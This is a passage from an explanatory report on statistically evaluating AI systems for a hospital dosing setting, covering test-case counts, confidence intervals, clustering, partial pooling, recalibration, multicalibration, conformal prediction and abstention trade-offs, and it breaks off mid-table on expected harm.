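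The tool did improve the intermediate measures. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used the tool. They also reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings and rated the advice safe or mostly safe in 92% of them. Clinicians followed that advice fully in only 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. As in Bean and colleagues' study, good advice did not always change what users did, even though these users had medical training.

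The trial doesn't rule out an effect of better notes and plans on health. Treatment failure was rarer than the researchers had expected, so a small benefit would have been hard to detect. They estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

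## How many test cases a domain needs

A hospital with good dosing questions still has to decide how many to ask. In the invented example, the model answered 72 of 100 correctly. Another 100 questions of the same kind would probably give a different score, so the hospital needs a range of plausible values for the model's true accuracy.

### An interval for one domain

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated tests, 95% of such ranges should include the true value. The simplest version extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured accuracy. The standard error is √(a(1 − a) / n), where a is the accuracy on n questions. For 72 correct answers out of 100, the standard error is 4.5 points and the interval is 63.2% to 80.8%. Wilson's method, which works better on small samples, gives 62.5% to 79.9%.

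Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many test cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, recommends choosing the precision first and then calculating the number of cases needed. For an accuracy near 80%, a margin of error of 5 percentage points takes about 246 cases, and a margin of 2 points takes about 1,537.

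Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing the standard error beside every score. His formulas assume many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated smaller tests and found that with 100 questions, the simple 95% intervals included the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

When a model gets 20 out of 20 cases right, the simple method fails, giving an interval of 100% to 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 98% would get all 20 right about two times in three, so the interval would usually exclude that accuracy. Wilson's method gives 84% to 100% for the same result. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's method or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. Either takes a line or two of code, so a hospital has little reason to use the simple method for a domain with few test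 cases.

Miller recommends analysing the difference on each question when two models answer the same questions. Suppose a hospital tests two models on 100 questions, and model A answers 72 correctly and model B answers 80. Treating the scores as unrelated gives an interval for B's lead of about −4 to 20 points. If the models differ on only 12 questions, with B right on ten and A on two, analysing the per-question differences narrows the interval to about 1 to 15 points. Hard questions tend to be hard for both models, and the paired analysis removes that shared variation.

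All these intervals account only for sampling error. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* points out that more questions and narrower intervals don't show whether a result carries over to actual use.

### When a test finds no errors

Suppose a model answers n independent questions without an error. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

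(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 3/n when n is large. For example, 300 answers without an error give a bound of about 1%. The table shows how many cases a hospital needs for each of three bounds if it allows no errors, and how many if it allows one.

| Error limit | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
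|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this arithmetic to safety benchmarks. If a model responds harmlessly to all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the upper bound on its rate of harmful responses is 0.57%. That supports a claim that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is below 0.1%, and only if the prompts are independent and represent the requests the model will get.

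The 3/n shortcut is well established in drug safety. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it as a regulatory requirement for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and notes that it also works for subgroups such as age groups. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* limits the shortcut to samples larger than 30. The exact formula also works for smaller samples and, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* notes, allows other confidence levels. To be 99% confident that the error rate is below 1%, a hospital would need 459 error-free cases.

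A single error can decide whether a model passes. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), 299 flawless runs are just enough to support a success rate of 99%, and one failure lowers the supported rate to 98.4%. The hospital therefore has to fix the number of cases before testing. If it plans 299 cases, extends the test to 473 after finding one error, and passes the model if it finds no more, a model with a 1% error rate will pass 7.6% of the time instead of at most 5%.

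A strict test can also reject a good model. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), a paper on certifying language models, distinguishes the risk of passing an unreliable model from the risk of rejecting a reliable one. A model with an error rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% limit, would make at least one error in 299 cases 45% of the time. With 473 cases and one error allowed, the hospital would reject it only 24% of the time.

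Graders can miss errors too. If a grader catches 84% of them, as GPT-5 did with the planted citation errors, 299 cases without a detected error support an upper limit on the error rate of about 1.2% rather than 1%.

### Counting only confident answers

If nurses act only on confident answers, the hospital needs to know the error rate among those answers. Suppose the model answers 500 dosing questions, 200 of its answers pass the confidence threshold, and none of the 200 is wrong. The 95% upper confidence bound on that error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or about 1.5%. Using all 500 answers would give 0.6%, which is too low because the 300 answers below the threshold aren't part of the group being measured.

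At the same rate of confident answers, the hospital would need about 750 questions to get 299 confident ones. If the model were more cautious and only 10% of its answers passed the threshold, the hospital would need about 3,000 questions.

*RubricWorld* (2026), a paper on automated graders, marks a claim as unsupported if there are too few eligible cases to establish it even with a perfect result. The same rule would help here. If only 40 confident answers concern newborns, the upper bound on the error rate for newborns is 7.2% even with no errors, so the test can't support a 1% limit for them.

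### Questions that come in clusters

The calculations so far assume independent questions, but many tests include several versions of the same case. If a model misjudges an asthma attack, it will probably misjudge the same attack when only the patient's sex changes. The design effect measures how much information this repetition costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of questions in each cluster and r is the correlation between results in the same cluster. Dividing the total number of questions by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent questions. This equals the total number of questions when r is 0 and the number of clusters when r is 1.

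The ChatGPT Health study's emergency results came from 16 variants of each of four vignettes. If the correlation between responses to the same vignette were 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 15 × 0.5 = 8.5, and the 64 responses would be equivalent to about 7.5 independent cases. Even if all 64 had been correct, the upper bound on the error rate would have been roughly 33%, compared with 4.6% for 64 independent cases. Adding variants would hardly help, because at this correlation four vignettes can never be equivalent to more than eight independent cases.

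The correlation between related questions varies widely across benchmarks. Miller examined MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Treating the ten versions of a problem as a cluster raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. This implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions, so the 2,500 questions give about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On DROP, where many questions share a reading passage, allowing for clusters tripled the standard error.

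*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between one small model's results on variants of the same school mathematics problem. With 100 questions from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. Programming tasks from the same software project had a typical correlation of only 0.04, so concentrating tasks in a few projects reduced precision much less. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as precise an estimate as 26 tasks chosen at random.

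Researchers agree less on how to correct for clustering when a test has few clusters. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation within clusters from the test's own results. Bowyer and colleagues found that the resulting confidence intervals are also too narrow in small tests, and recommend a Bayesian model that includes the clusters. Qiu resampled whole clusters, a method similar to Miller's, and got 95% intervals that included the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% with two software projects.

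Qiu instead estimated the correlation from earlier results or a pilot test and used it to widen the ordinary intervals, which then included the true score 93% to 98% of the time. This is probably better for a test like the one with four vignettes, because four cases provide very little evidence of how much cases differ. But Qiu tested it on only two benchmarks, and the correlation depends on the model as well as the questions.

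Repeated answers to one question also form a cluster. In one of Miller's examples, where difficulty is spread evenly, collecting two answers per question reduces the variance of the score by a third, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. The value of repeats depends on where the variation comes from. NIST describes two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. Results varied more between questions on word problems about tables, but more between attempts at the same question on logic problems. Repeats would help more with the logic problems, and new questions would help more with the table problems.

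### Partial pooling between domains

If a hospital has only 20 questions in a domain, it can use results from other domains to make the estimate less noisy. Partial pooling moves each domain's score towards the overall average:

pooled estimate = (correct answers + k × average) / (questions + k)

The prior weight, k, is the number of questions that the model's overall average counts for. If that average is 80% and k is 20, a model that answers 12 of a domain's 20 questions correctly gets an estimate of (12 + 16) / 40, or 70%. If it answers 120 of 200 correctly, its domain score is still 60%, but the estimate falls to about 62% because the larger sample outweighs the average.

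The best k is roughly the number of questions at which a domain's own score is as good an estimate of its true accuracy as the overall average is. When overall accuracy is near 80%, that number is 64 if domains typically differ from the average by 5 points and 4 if they differ by 20. For a domain with 12 correct answers out of 20, the estimated accuracy would be 75% in the first case and 63% in the second.

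*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) tests a more elaborate version on four small open models. The method predicts a topic's accuracy from results on other topics, then combines the prediction with the topic's own score. On multiple-choice benchmarks, the combined estimate had a mean squared error 30% lower on average than the topic's own score. Its 95% intervals were 20% narrower, but some included the true accuracy less than 95% of the time.

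Pooling improves the estimates on average across topics, but it can make the estimate worse for the domain that matters most. Suppose the model's true accuracy on dosing is 60% and the hospital requires an estimate of at least 65%. With 20 dosing questions, the score on those questions alone would meet that requirement 42% of the time. The pooled estimate, with an average of 80% and k = 20, would meet it 87% of the time.

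*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends partial pooling, particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Bowyer and colleagues instead recommend treating each subtask separately, and warn that prior assumptions about a model's performance can bias the results. The software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases.

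*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind NIST's announcement, demonstrates mixed models, which estimate question difficulty and AI model ability together. According to NIST, mixed models can give narrower intervals than simple averages but need more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

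The choice matters much less in large domains. Luettgau and colleagues applied pooling to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results in two domains with more than 1,000 questions each, and the estimates (47% for coding and 84% for reasoning) were close to the raw scores. For small domains, a hospital can use pooled estimates to decide where to collect more questions, but should base approval for dosing only on the dosing results. It could also publish both estimates, since running the second analysis takes little work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) fitted separate and pooled models to the same five tasks.

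### False alarms across many domains

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% in each of 40 domains, and the hospital asks 20 questions in each. The chance of getting 12 or fewer right in a particular domain is 3.2%, but the chance of doing so in at least one of the 40 is 73%. A score of 60% in the worst domain is therefore weak evidence of a real weakness, as are the extreme model profiles in Cacioli's atlas.

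The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the allowed 5% risk of a false alarm by the number of domains. With 40 domains and 20 questions each, the hospital would flag only scores of 9 or lower. It would then catch a domain with a true accuracy of 60% only 13% of the time, compared with 58% if it flagged scores of 12 or lower. With the same correction, the hospital would need 666 error-free cases in each domain, rather than 299, to be 95% confident that all 40 meet a 1% limit.

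Luettgau and colleagues argue that their method needs no correction because it estimates all the domains together. This pooling reduces false alarms by moving extreme scores towards the average, but it moves scores that reflect real weaknesses as well as those that are low by chance. A hospital therefore still has to decide how many real weaknesses it is willing to miss.

They also declare two results equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other, which is riskier. If a model gets 7 of 10 dosing questions right, Wilson's interval runs from about 40% to 89%. An interval of 78% to 82% from a large general test would fit inside it, but only because the dosing test is too small, and the model's dosing accuracy could easily be 50%.

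It is safer to treat the first test as a screen and retest any flagged domain with new questions. On 100 new questions, a domain with a true accuracy of 80% would score 70% or less about 1% of the time, while one with a true accuracy of 60% would do so about 98% of the time. The hospital should not add the original 20 results to the second test, because it chose the domain for its low score on them. The screen would still miss 42% of domains with a true accuracy of 60%, so domains where errors are dangerous, such as dosing, need a large test from the start.

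### Sampling rare cases on purpose

If 2% of a hospital's dosing questions concern newborns, a random sample of 500 will include about ten of them. The hospital could instead use stratified sampling, drawing 200 questions about newborns and 300 about other patients, and reweight the results as the law firm did with its false-premise questions.

Suppose the model gets 30 of the 200 newborn questions wrong (15%) and 9 of the other 300 wrong (3%). Weighted by actual use, the overall error rate is 3.2%. The newborn error rate has a standard error of 2.5 points, compared with about 11 points for a random sample with ten newborn questions. The overall rate is slightly less precise, with a standard error of 1.0 point instead of 0.8, because the hospital tested fewer ordinary cases.

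Reweighting can also correct some of the bias in an existing test set. In Qiu's programming experiment, choosing projects with equal probability made the average score 3 to 4 points too low, and reweighting by difficulty removed most of the bias.

If errors are possible in only a small part of a domain, testing only that part can greatly reduce the number of cases needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), a paper on software reliability, calculates a total failure rate as a region's share of use multiplied by the failure rate inside it. Suppose software proved correct calculates 98% of doses and the language model handles the other 2%. To keep the overall error rate below 0.1%, the hospital needs the model's error rate to be below 0.1% / 2%, or 5%. It could support that with 59 error-free cases from the model's share, instead of 2,995 from all dosing questions. The overall limit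 would still allow the model to get one in twenty of its own doses wrong, so the hospital would also need a separate limit for the patients who receive them.

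## Adjusting confidence and abstention for each domain

If a large enough test shows that a hospital's model is overconfident about doses, the hospital can correct the confidence figures for dosing questions, or have the model abstain on them more often, instead of rejecting it. Either way, the hospital first has to decide what chance of error is acceptable in an answer that a nurse will act on.

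### When an answer is worth giving

Let a right answer be worth B, let a wrong one cost L, and count an abstention as zero. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected value of giving it is

pB − (1 − p)L

This is positive when p(B + L) is greater than L, so the model should answer only when

p > L / (B + L)

If a wrong dose does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, L = 19B and the threshold is 19/20, or 95%. If L = B, the threshold is 50%, and if L = 99B, it is 99%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to B, so the hospital doesn't have to assign an absolute value to either outcome.

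Abstaining usually carries a loss too, such as a pharmacist's time. If that loss is A, the threshold falls to (L − A) / (B + L). Chow's classic 1970 version of this rule assigns a loss of 0 to a right answer, 1 to a wrong one and c to an abstention, so the threshold is 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't require the exact probability. If c is 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above the threshold of 0.8. The hospital therefore needs accurate confidence figures near its threshold but can tolerate errors elsewhere.

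Every benchmark's scoring rule implies a confidence threshold above which a model should answer rather than abstain. AA-Omniscience deducts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so its threshold is 50% in both medicine and history. If a benchmark counts only right answers, the threshold is zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for "I don't know".

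The paper recommends stating a threshold t in the instructions and deducting t / (1 − t) points for each error, which is the same rule with B = 1. A threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9 points. (For 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) The paper describes penalties based on real harm as impractical for general benchmarks, because harm depends on the application and the users. This is less of an obstacle for a hospital, because it knows how the system will be used and by whom.

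### Putting the threshold in the prompt

A user can write the threshold into a prompt, but the model has to learn to follow it. Models trained with earlier methods abstained about equally often whatever the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to a training method that compares several attempts at the same question. The method subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. The division removes the difference between a small penalty and a large one. If half the attempts are right and half are wrong, rewards of 1 and −1 (a 50% threshold) and rewards of 1 and −9 (a 90% threshold) both end up as 1 and −1.

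He and colleagues left out the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds to stop the largest penalties from destabilising training. They then tested a 4-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the model's average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

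The model responded to the threshold but did not meet it. If every answer it gave had at least a 90% chance of being right, its accuracy at the highest threshold would be at least 90%, not 81%. The 81% is also an average over eight benchmarks, so the hospital would still have to measure the model's accuracy on dosing questions with a stated threshold of 90%.

### One threshold, different error rates

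A hospital could instead keep the model as it is and choose a threshold from pooled test results. In this invented example, 400 answers have a stated confidence of 95%, and the last column shows their total value if L = 19B.

| Domain | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 350 | 338 | 12 | 96.6% | +110B |
| Dosing | 50 | 42 | 8 | 84% | −110B |
| Total | 400 | 380 | 20 | 95% | 0 |

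The error rate is 3.4% for general questions and 16% for doses, and the harm from the dosing answers cancels all the benefit from the others. When the two groups are pooled, accuracy is exactly 95%, so the answers seem to be at the break-even point.

The hospital could raise the confidence threshold for dosing questions until the answers above it are reliable enough. A wrong dose may also do more harm than a wrong answer to a general question, which is a separate reason for a higher threshold. It is clearer to handle these problems separately, by first correcting the confidence figures so that 95% means the same accuracy in every domain, and then setting each domain's threshold according to the harm its errors cause.

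### Recalibrating on the domain's own answers

The simplest correction is histogram binning. Staff grade a sample of the model's dosing answers, group them into confidence bands, and replace the confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right. In the example, a stated confidence of 95% becomes 84% for dosing questions and 96.6% for general questions. With a 95% threshold, the model would then answer the general questions and abstain on the dosing questions.

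The new 84% figure is based on only 50 answers, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 71% to 92%. The whole interval is still below the threshold, so the decision to abstain is well supported.

If there are too few marked answers to fill every band, the hospital can fit a curve instead. One method, Platt scaling, converts the confidence to log-odds, multiplies it by a number w, adds a number b, and converts the result back to a probability. With w = 1 and b = −1.3, a confidence of 95% becomes 84% and one of 99% becomes 96%, so the model could still answer the dosing questions on which it was most confident. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of correcting confidence. Platt scaling had the lowest error in five of six comparisons, while isotonic regression, which is more flexible, was unstable when there were few answers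 to learn from.

Neither method can show which 8 of the 50 dosing answers are wrong, because all 50 have the same confidence. To find the wrong ones, the hospital needs more information about each question or answer.

### Multicalibration for overlapping domains

Correcting each domain separately works only if no question belongs to two domains. A question about a child's dose belongs to both dosing and paediatrics, and the two corrections may conflict. Multicalibration handles this by requiring calibration within every group in a chosen collection, even when groups overlap.

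*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration to prevent discrimination. A bank's predictions are calibrated for a poor community if they give every member the community's average chance of repaying a loan, but this hurts members who are very likely to repay. Calibration within smaller groups, such as the community's qualified applicants, would prevent this.

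Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, applied the idea to language models. They formed groups by clustering similar questions and by asking the model yes-or-no questions about each prompt. An evaluator could also add the miscalibrated regions that a discovery method finds. The basic algorithm has four steps:

1. For every combination of group and confidence level, find the difference between the confidence and the share of answers that were right.
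2. Square each difference, multiply it by the combination's share of all answers, and choose the combination with the largest result.
3. Replace the confidence of the answers in that combination with the share that were right. This is called a patch.
4. Repeat until the remaining error in every group is below a chosen tolerance.

Here is a small invented example with 1,000 answers, all with a confidence of 90%.

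| Questions | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's doses | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Adults' doses | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| Other questions about children | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Everything else | 600 | 580 | 96.7% |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The hospital chooses three groups: all questions, dosing (140 of 200 right, or 70%) and children (200 of 250 right, or 80%).

The error is 0.2 × 0.20² = 0.008 for dosing, 0.25 × 0.10² = 0.0025 for children, and zero for all questions together. Dosing has the largest error, so the first patch sets the confidence of all 200 dosing answers to 70%.

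The second patch applies to children's questions with a confidence of 70%, which now have the largest error. These are the 50 questions about children's doses. Only 40% of the answers were right, so the error is 0.05 × 0.30² = 0.0045. The next largest error is for all questions still at 90%, where 95% of the answers were right, giving 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.002. The patch lowers the confidence for the children's doses to 40%.

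Each patch lowers the Brier score by exactly the error it removes, from 0.09 to 0.082 and then to 0.0775. But the second patch undoes part of the first. Answers about adults' doses still have a confidence of 70%, which was correct for all doses together, although 80% of the adult answers were right. Two more patches raise the confidence of these answers to 80% and that of the answers now at 90% to 95%. With a tolerance of 0.001, the algorithm then stops.

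The answers to the other questions about children still have a confidence of 95%, although only 90% were right. Their error, 0.2 × 0.05² = 0.0005, is within the tolerance. If nurses acted on every answer with a confidence of 95% or above, they would act on all 200 of these answers, including 20 wrong ones. The hospital should therefore choose a tolerance small enough to detect errors that matter at its threshold.

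Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration barely reduces overall accuracy. Detommaso and colleagues cite a proof that the algorithm always stops in fewer than 4/α² rounds, where α is the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.001, this worst-case limit is 4 million rounds, but the example needed four rounds.

Overfitting is a more practical problem. The second patch is based on only 50 answers, so the true accuracy on children's doses could be from about 28% to 54%. With many groups and confidence levels, the algorithm may make patches that reflect only chance. Detommaso and colleagues reduce this risk by estimating errors over all answers at or below a confidence level, rather than at exactly that level, so that each patch uses more data. An evaluator can also set aside some marked answers and stop when further patches no longer improve the Brier score on them.

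### Clues in the model's written reasoning

Answers on the same topic with the same confidence can still differ greatly in reliability. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) looks for signs of these differences in the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

The researchers used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and four sets of questions: MMLU, MMLU-Pro, and two collections of short factual questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. After each answer, they asked the model whether the answer was true or false, and used the relative probability of "True" as the starting confidence. Software grouped the questions by topic. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, read only Qwen's written reasoning and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or corrected an earlier step. The researchers then ran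 the multicalibration algorithm with the topic groups alone, and again with the reasoning groups added.

Computer security shows why the reasoning helps. Among answers with a topic-corrected confidence between 70% and 80%, confidence averaged 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, so the band looked calibrated. But only 50.0% of answers were right when the model had seriously considered more than one answer in its reasoning, compared with 90.6% of the rest, even though average confidence was about 76% in both groups.

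These percentages imply 17 correct answers out of 34 and 48 out of 53. Even with so few answers, the 95% intervals (34% to 66% and 80% to 96%) don't overlap. But the researchers chose this case from 39 MMLU topics as an illustration, so the typical difference is probably smaller.

The table shows Brier scores on questions the algorithm had not used. The second row shows the score when the confidence for every answer is set to the model's average accuracy. This row is not from the paper.

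| Confidence | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Same for every answer | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
| Corrected by confidence band only | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Corrected with topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Corrected with topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning groups reduced the Brier score by 4.5% (PopQA) to 15.0% (MMLU-Pro) compared with topics alone. Correction by confidence band produced a much larger improvement, but on MMLU and MMLU-Pro it did hardly better than assigning every answer the same confidence. The correction removed the overconfidence but gave users little help in choosing between answers, and most of that help came from the topics and reasoning groups.

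Calibration within topics stayed about the same when the researchers added the reasoning groups, so the gain came mainly from separating good and bad answers within a topic. A simpler version that used only the length of the reasoning and the frequency of words such as "perhaps" and "however" provided more than half of the gain on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The correction can work even if the reasoning doesn't show how the model reached its answer, as long as features of the reasoning are associated with errors. That association could change with a new version of the model, so a hospital should check the correction after every update.

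### Borrowing a correction from another domain

All these methods need marked answers to questions that represent actual use. Fedorova and colleagues tested what happens without them by fitting corrections on one set of questions and applying them to another. A correction by confidence band, fitted on PopQA, worsened the Brier score on MMLU from 0.233 to 0.439. The model had answered only 21% of PopQA questions correctly, compared with 83% on MMLU, so the correction made its confidence in its MMLU answers far too low.

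Corrections that used both topics and reasoning transferred better. They improved on the original confidence in 11 of 12 transfers, but always did worse than the same method fitted on the target questions. Corrections that used reasoning alone transferred even better in 11 of the 12, perhaps because signs of doubt mean about the same thing in any subject.

Yeh and colleagues found cases where a confidence correction fitted on another domain worked better than one fitted on the domain being tested. Their system corrects a model's confidence with Platt scaling, then rewrites the answer with phrases such as "probably" to match. Three other language models rate how confident the new wording sounds. The researchers tested five open models, fitting the correction on 30% of one dataset and testing it on the rest of that dataset and on two others.

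The clearest case was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, when confidence was based on token probabilities. A correction derived from TruthfulQA itself reduced the calibration error there by 42.3%, while one derived from SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading-comprehension questions, reduced it by 61.4%.

Yeh and colleagues argue that a domain where confidence is only slightly too high provides little signal for learning a correction. Stronger overconfidence produces a firmer correction, which carries over to another domain if both err in the same direction. This fits the clearest case, since token confidence was 28 points too high on SQuAD and 23 on TruthfulQA. But when the researchers measured confidence by agreement between samples, it was 33 points too high on both, and SQuAD's correction still did better on TruthfulQA (49.8% compared with 45.0%).

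The rewriting may be part of the reason. After TruthfulQA's own correction, the reworded answers of four of the five models still had a calibration error between 0.23 and 0.25. Before rewriting, the corrected token figures had an average error of 0.085 across all three datasets. If rewording loses part of the correction, an overly strong correction could give better results by making up for the loss. That correction would then be a poor choice for a hospital that uses the numbers directly.

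A hospital with only a few graded answers to dosing questions could start with a confidence correction from another medical domain, provided those answers show a similar degree of overconfidence. As it grades more answers, it can fit a correction to them, test both corrections on new dosing questions, and keep the better one.

### Guarantees for groups

Recalibration usually improves confidence figures but doesn't guarantee anything about the next case. Conformal prediction provides a guarantee, but for a range of values or a set of possible answers rather than a single answer. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure.

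Suppose the doctor has a prediction model and 99 earlier patients whose results weren't used to build it. The doctor calculates the model's error for each of them and sorts the errors by size. If the 95th smallest is 8 mmHg, the range for a new patient is the prediction plus or minus 8 mmHg. The new patient's error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 errors, so it has a 95% chance of being one of the 95 smallest. This holds only if the new patient comes from the same population as the others. It holds even if the model is poor, though the ranges will be wider.

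For a multiple-choice question, the method keeps the set of options whose probabilities are above a cutoff calculated in the same way. A hospital could let nurses act on the answer when only one option is left and have them call a pharmacist when there are several. But the 95% applies to all the sets together. If half of the sets contain one option, and all the sets that miss the correct answer are in that half, 10% of the answers that nurses act on are wrong.

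The guarantee is also an average over patients. As Barber and colleagues point out, the doctor's ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they are right often enough for older ones. With a 95% guarantee, this could happen to a group that makes up 5% of all patients.

Group-wise conformal prediction avoids this by calculating a separate cutoff from each group's own cases, so the rank argument holds within each group. For a 95% guarantee, each group needs at least 19 cases, because with fewer, even a cutoff set at the largest observed error can't guarantee 95% coverage. If a patient belongs to two groups, the doctor can use the wider of the two ranges, which preserves both guarantees.

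### Why no method can guarantee every individual case

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can keep dividing patients into smaller groups until each patient has a personal guarantee, unless it makes assumptions about the population. Barber and colleagues restate these results.

Suppose a method guarantees every patient in any population a 95% chance that its range contains their response to a drug. If patients differ in continuous measurements such as weight, the range must have infinite expected width. The data will almost certainly contain nobody identical to the new patient. A second population could differ from the first only in how patients extremely similar to this one respond to the drug. If there are few enough of them, the data will probably contain none, and the method will give the same range for both populations. The range has to meet the guarantee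 in both, and the unusual response could be anything, so the range has to include practically every value.

Barber and colleagues show that a weaker requirement hardly helps. Suppose a doctor wants 95% coverage in every possible subgroup that includes at least 10% of patients. Ranges that cover 99.5% of all patients would achieve this, because even if the other 0.5% were all in one subgroup of that size, they would make up only 5% of it. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better, and such ranges are usually much too wide to be useful.

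A hospital therefore has to choose its groups in advance or assume, for example, that similar patients respond similarly. That assumption is often reasonable for blood pressure but riskier for a language model's errors, because the model can be much more likely to answer one question correctly than another with a similar meaning.

### When abstention helps some groups and harms others

A confidence threshold can make a system more accurate on average but less accurate for the people it already serves worst. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), using five image and text datasets on which models tend to rely on a misleading clue. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Many patients with this condition already have a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss untreated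 patients.

These invented figures show how abstention can make matters worse:

| Patients | All answers | Confident answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid but no tube | 40 of 100 right (40%) | 10 of 40 right (25%) |
| Everyone else | 810 of 900 right (90%) | 594 of 600 right (99%) |
| Total | 850 of 1,000 right (85%) | 604 of 640 right (94%) |

The model is confident about many untreated patients because it detects no tube. Abstaining removes 30 right and 30 wrong answers for untreated patients. Fewer than half of the model's answers for this group were right before abstention, so its accuracy on them falls, even though total accuracy rises by 9 points.

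Average accuracy rose with abstention on all five datasets. On CelebA, where the task is to identify hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell. On three others, including the X-ray dataset, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the examples raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. Every group gained, but the gap between these two grew from 12 points to 20.

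Jones and colleagues also calculated that if the same numbers of right and wrong answers had been spread over the groups without regard to membership, the worst groups would have done better than they did with the models' own confidence. The models were image and text classifiers from 2020 or earlier, so the effect could be quite different in size in current language models, but its cause, confident errors concentrated in one group, is not specific to those classifiers.

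In the experiments, abstention improved accuracy in every group when the model was trained with a method that makes accuracy more equal across groups. That method needs group labels during training, which a hospital that buys a finished model can't supply. The hospital can set a separate threshold for a group only if it can recognise the group beforehand. It can do this for patients without a chest tube, but not for patients with untreated fluid, because the test is meant to find them. For each group it can recognise, the hospital should check how accuracy changes as the threshold rises. If accuracy falls, raising the threshold won't help, and a person should handle that group's cases.

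## What evidence is enough to use a system in a given setting

Correcting a model's confidence and passing risky questions to people will reduce a hospital's dosing errors, but some will remain. Whether the hospital should use the model then depends on how much harm the remaining errors would do and what would happen to patients without the model.

### Calculating expected harm

A hospital can estimate the harm from a system's errors by multiplying four numbers:

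expected harm = uses × confident-error rate × share of errors not caught × severity

The confident-error rate here is the share of all uses in which the system gives a confident wrong answer. Suppose nurses ask 10,000 dosing questions a month, the confident-error rate is 1%, and staff fail to catch 20% of those errors. Staff would then miss 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 20 confident errors a month. These might irritate 20 patients' skin if the questions were about acne creams, but could kill some of the 20 if they were about blood thinners.

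Errors of different severity need separate calculations, because staff may not catch them equally often. These invented figures give the same total of 20:

| Type of error | Confident errors a month | Not caught | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 80 | 10% | 8 |
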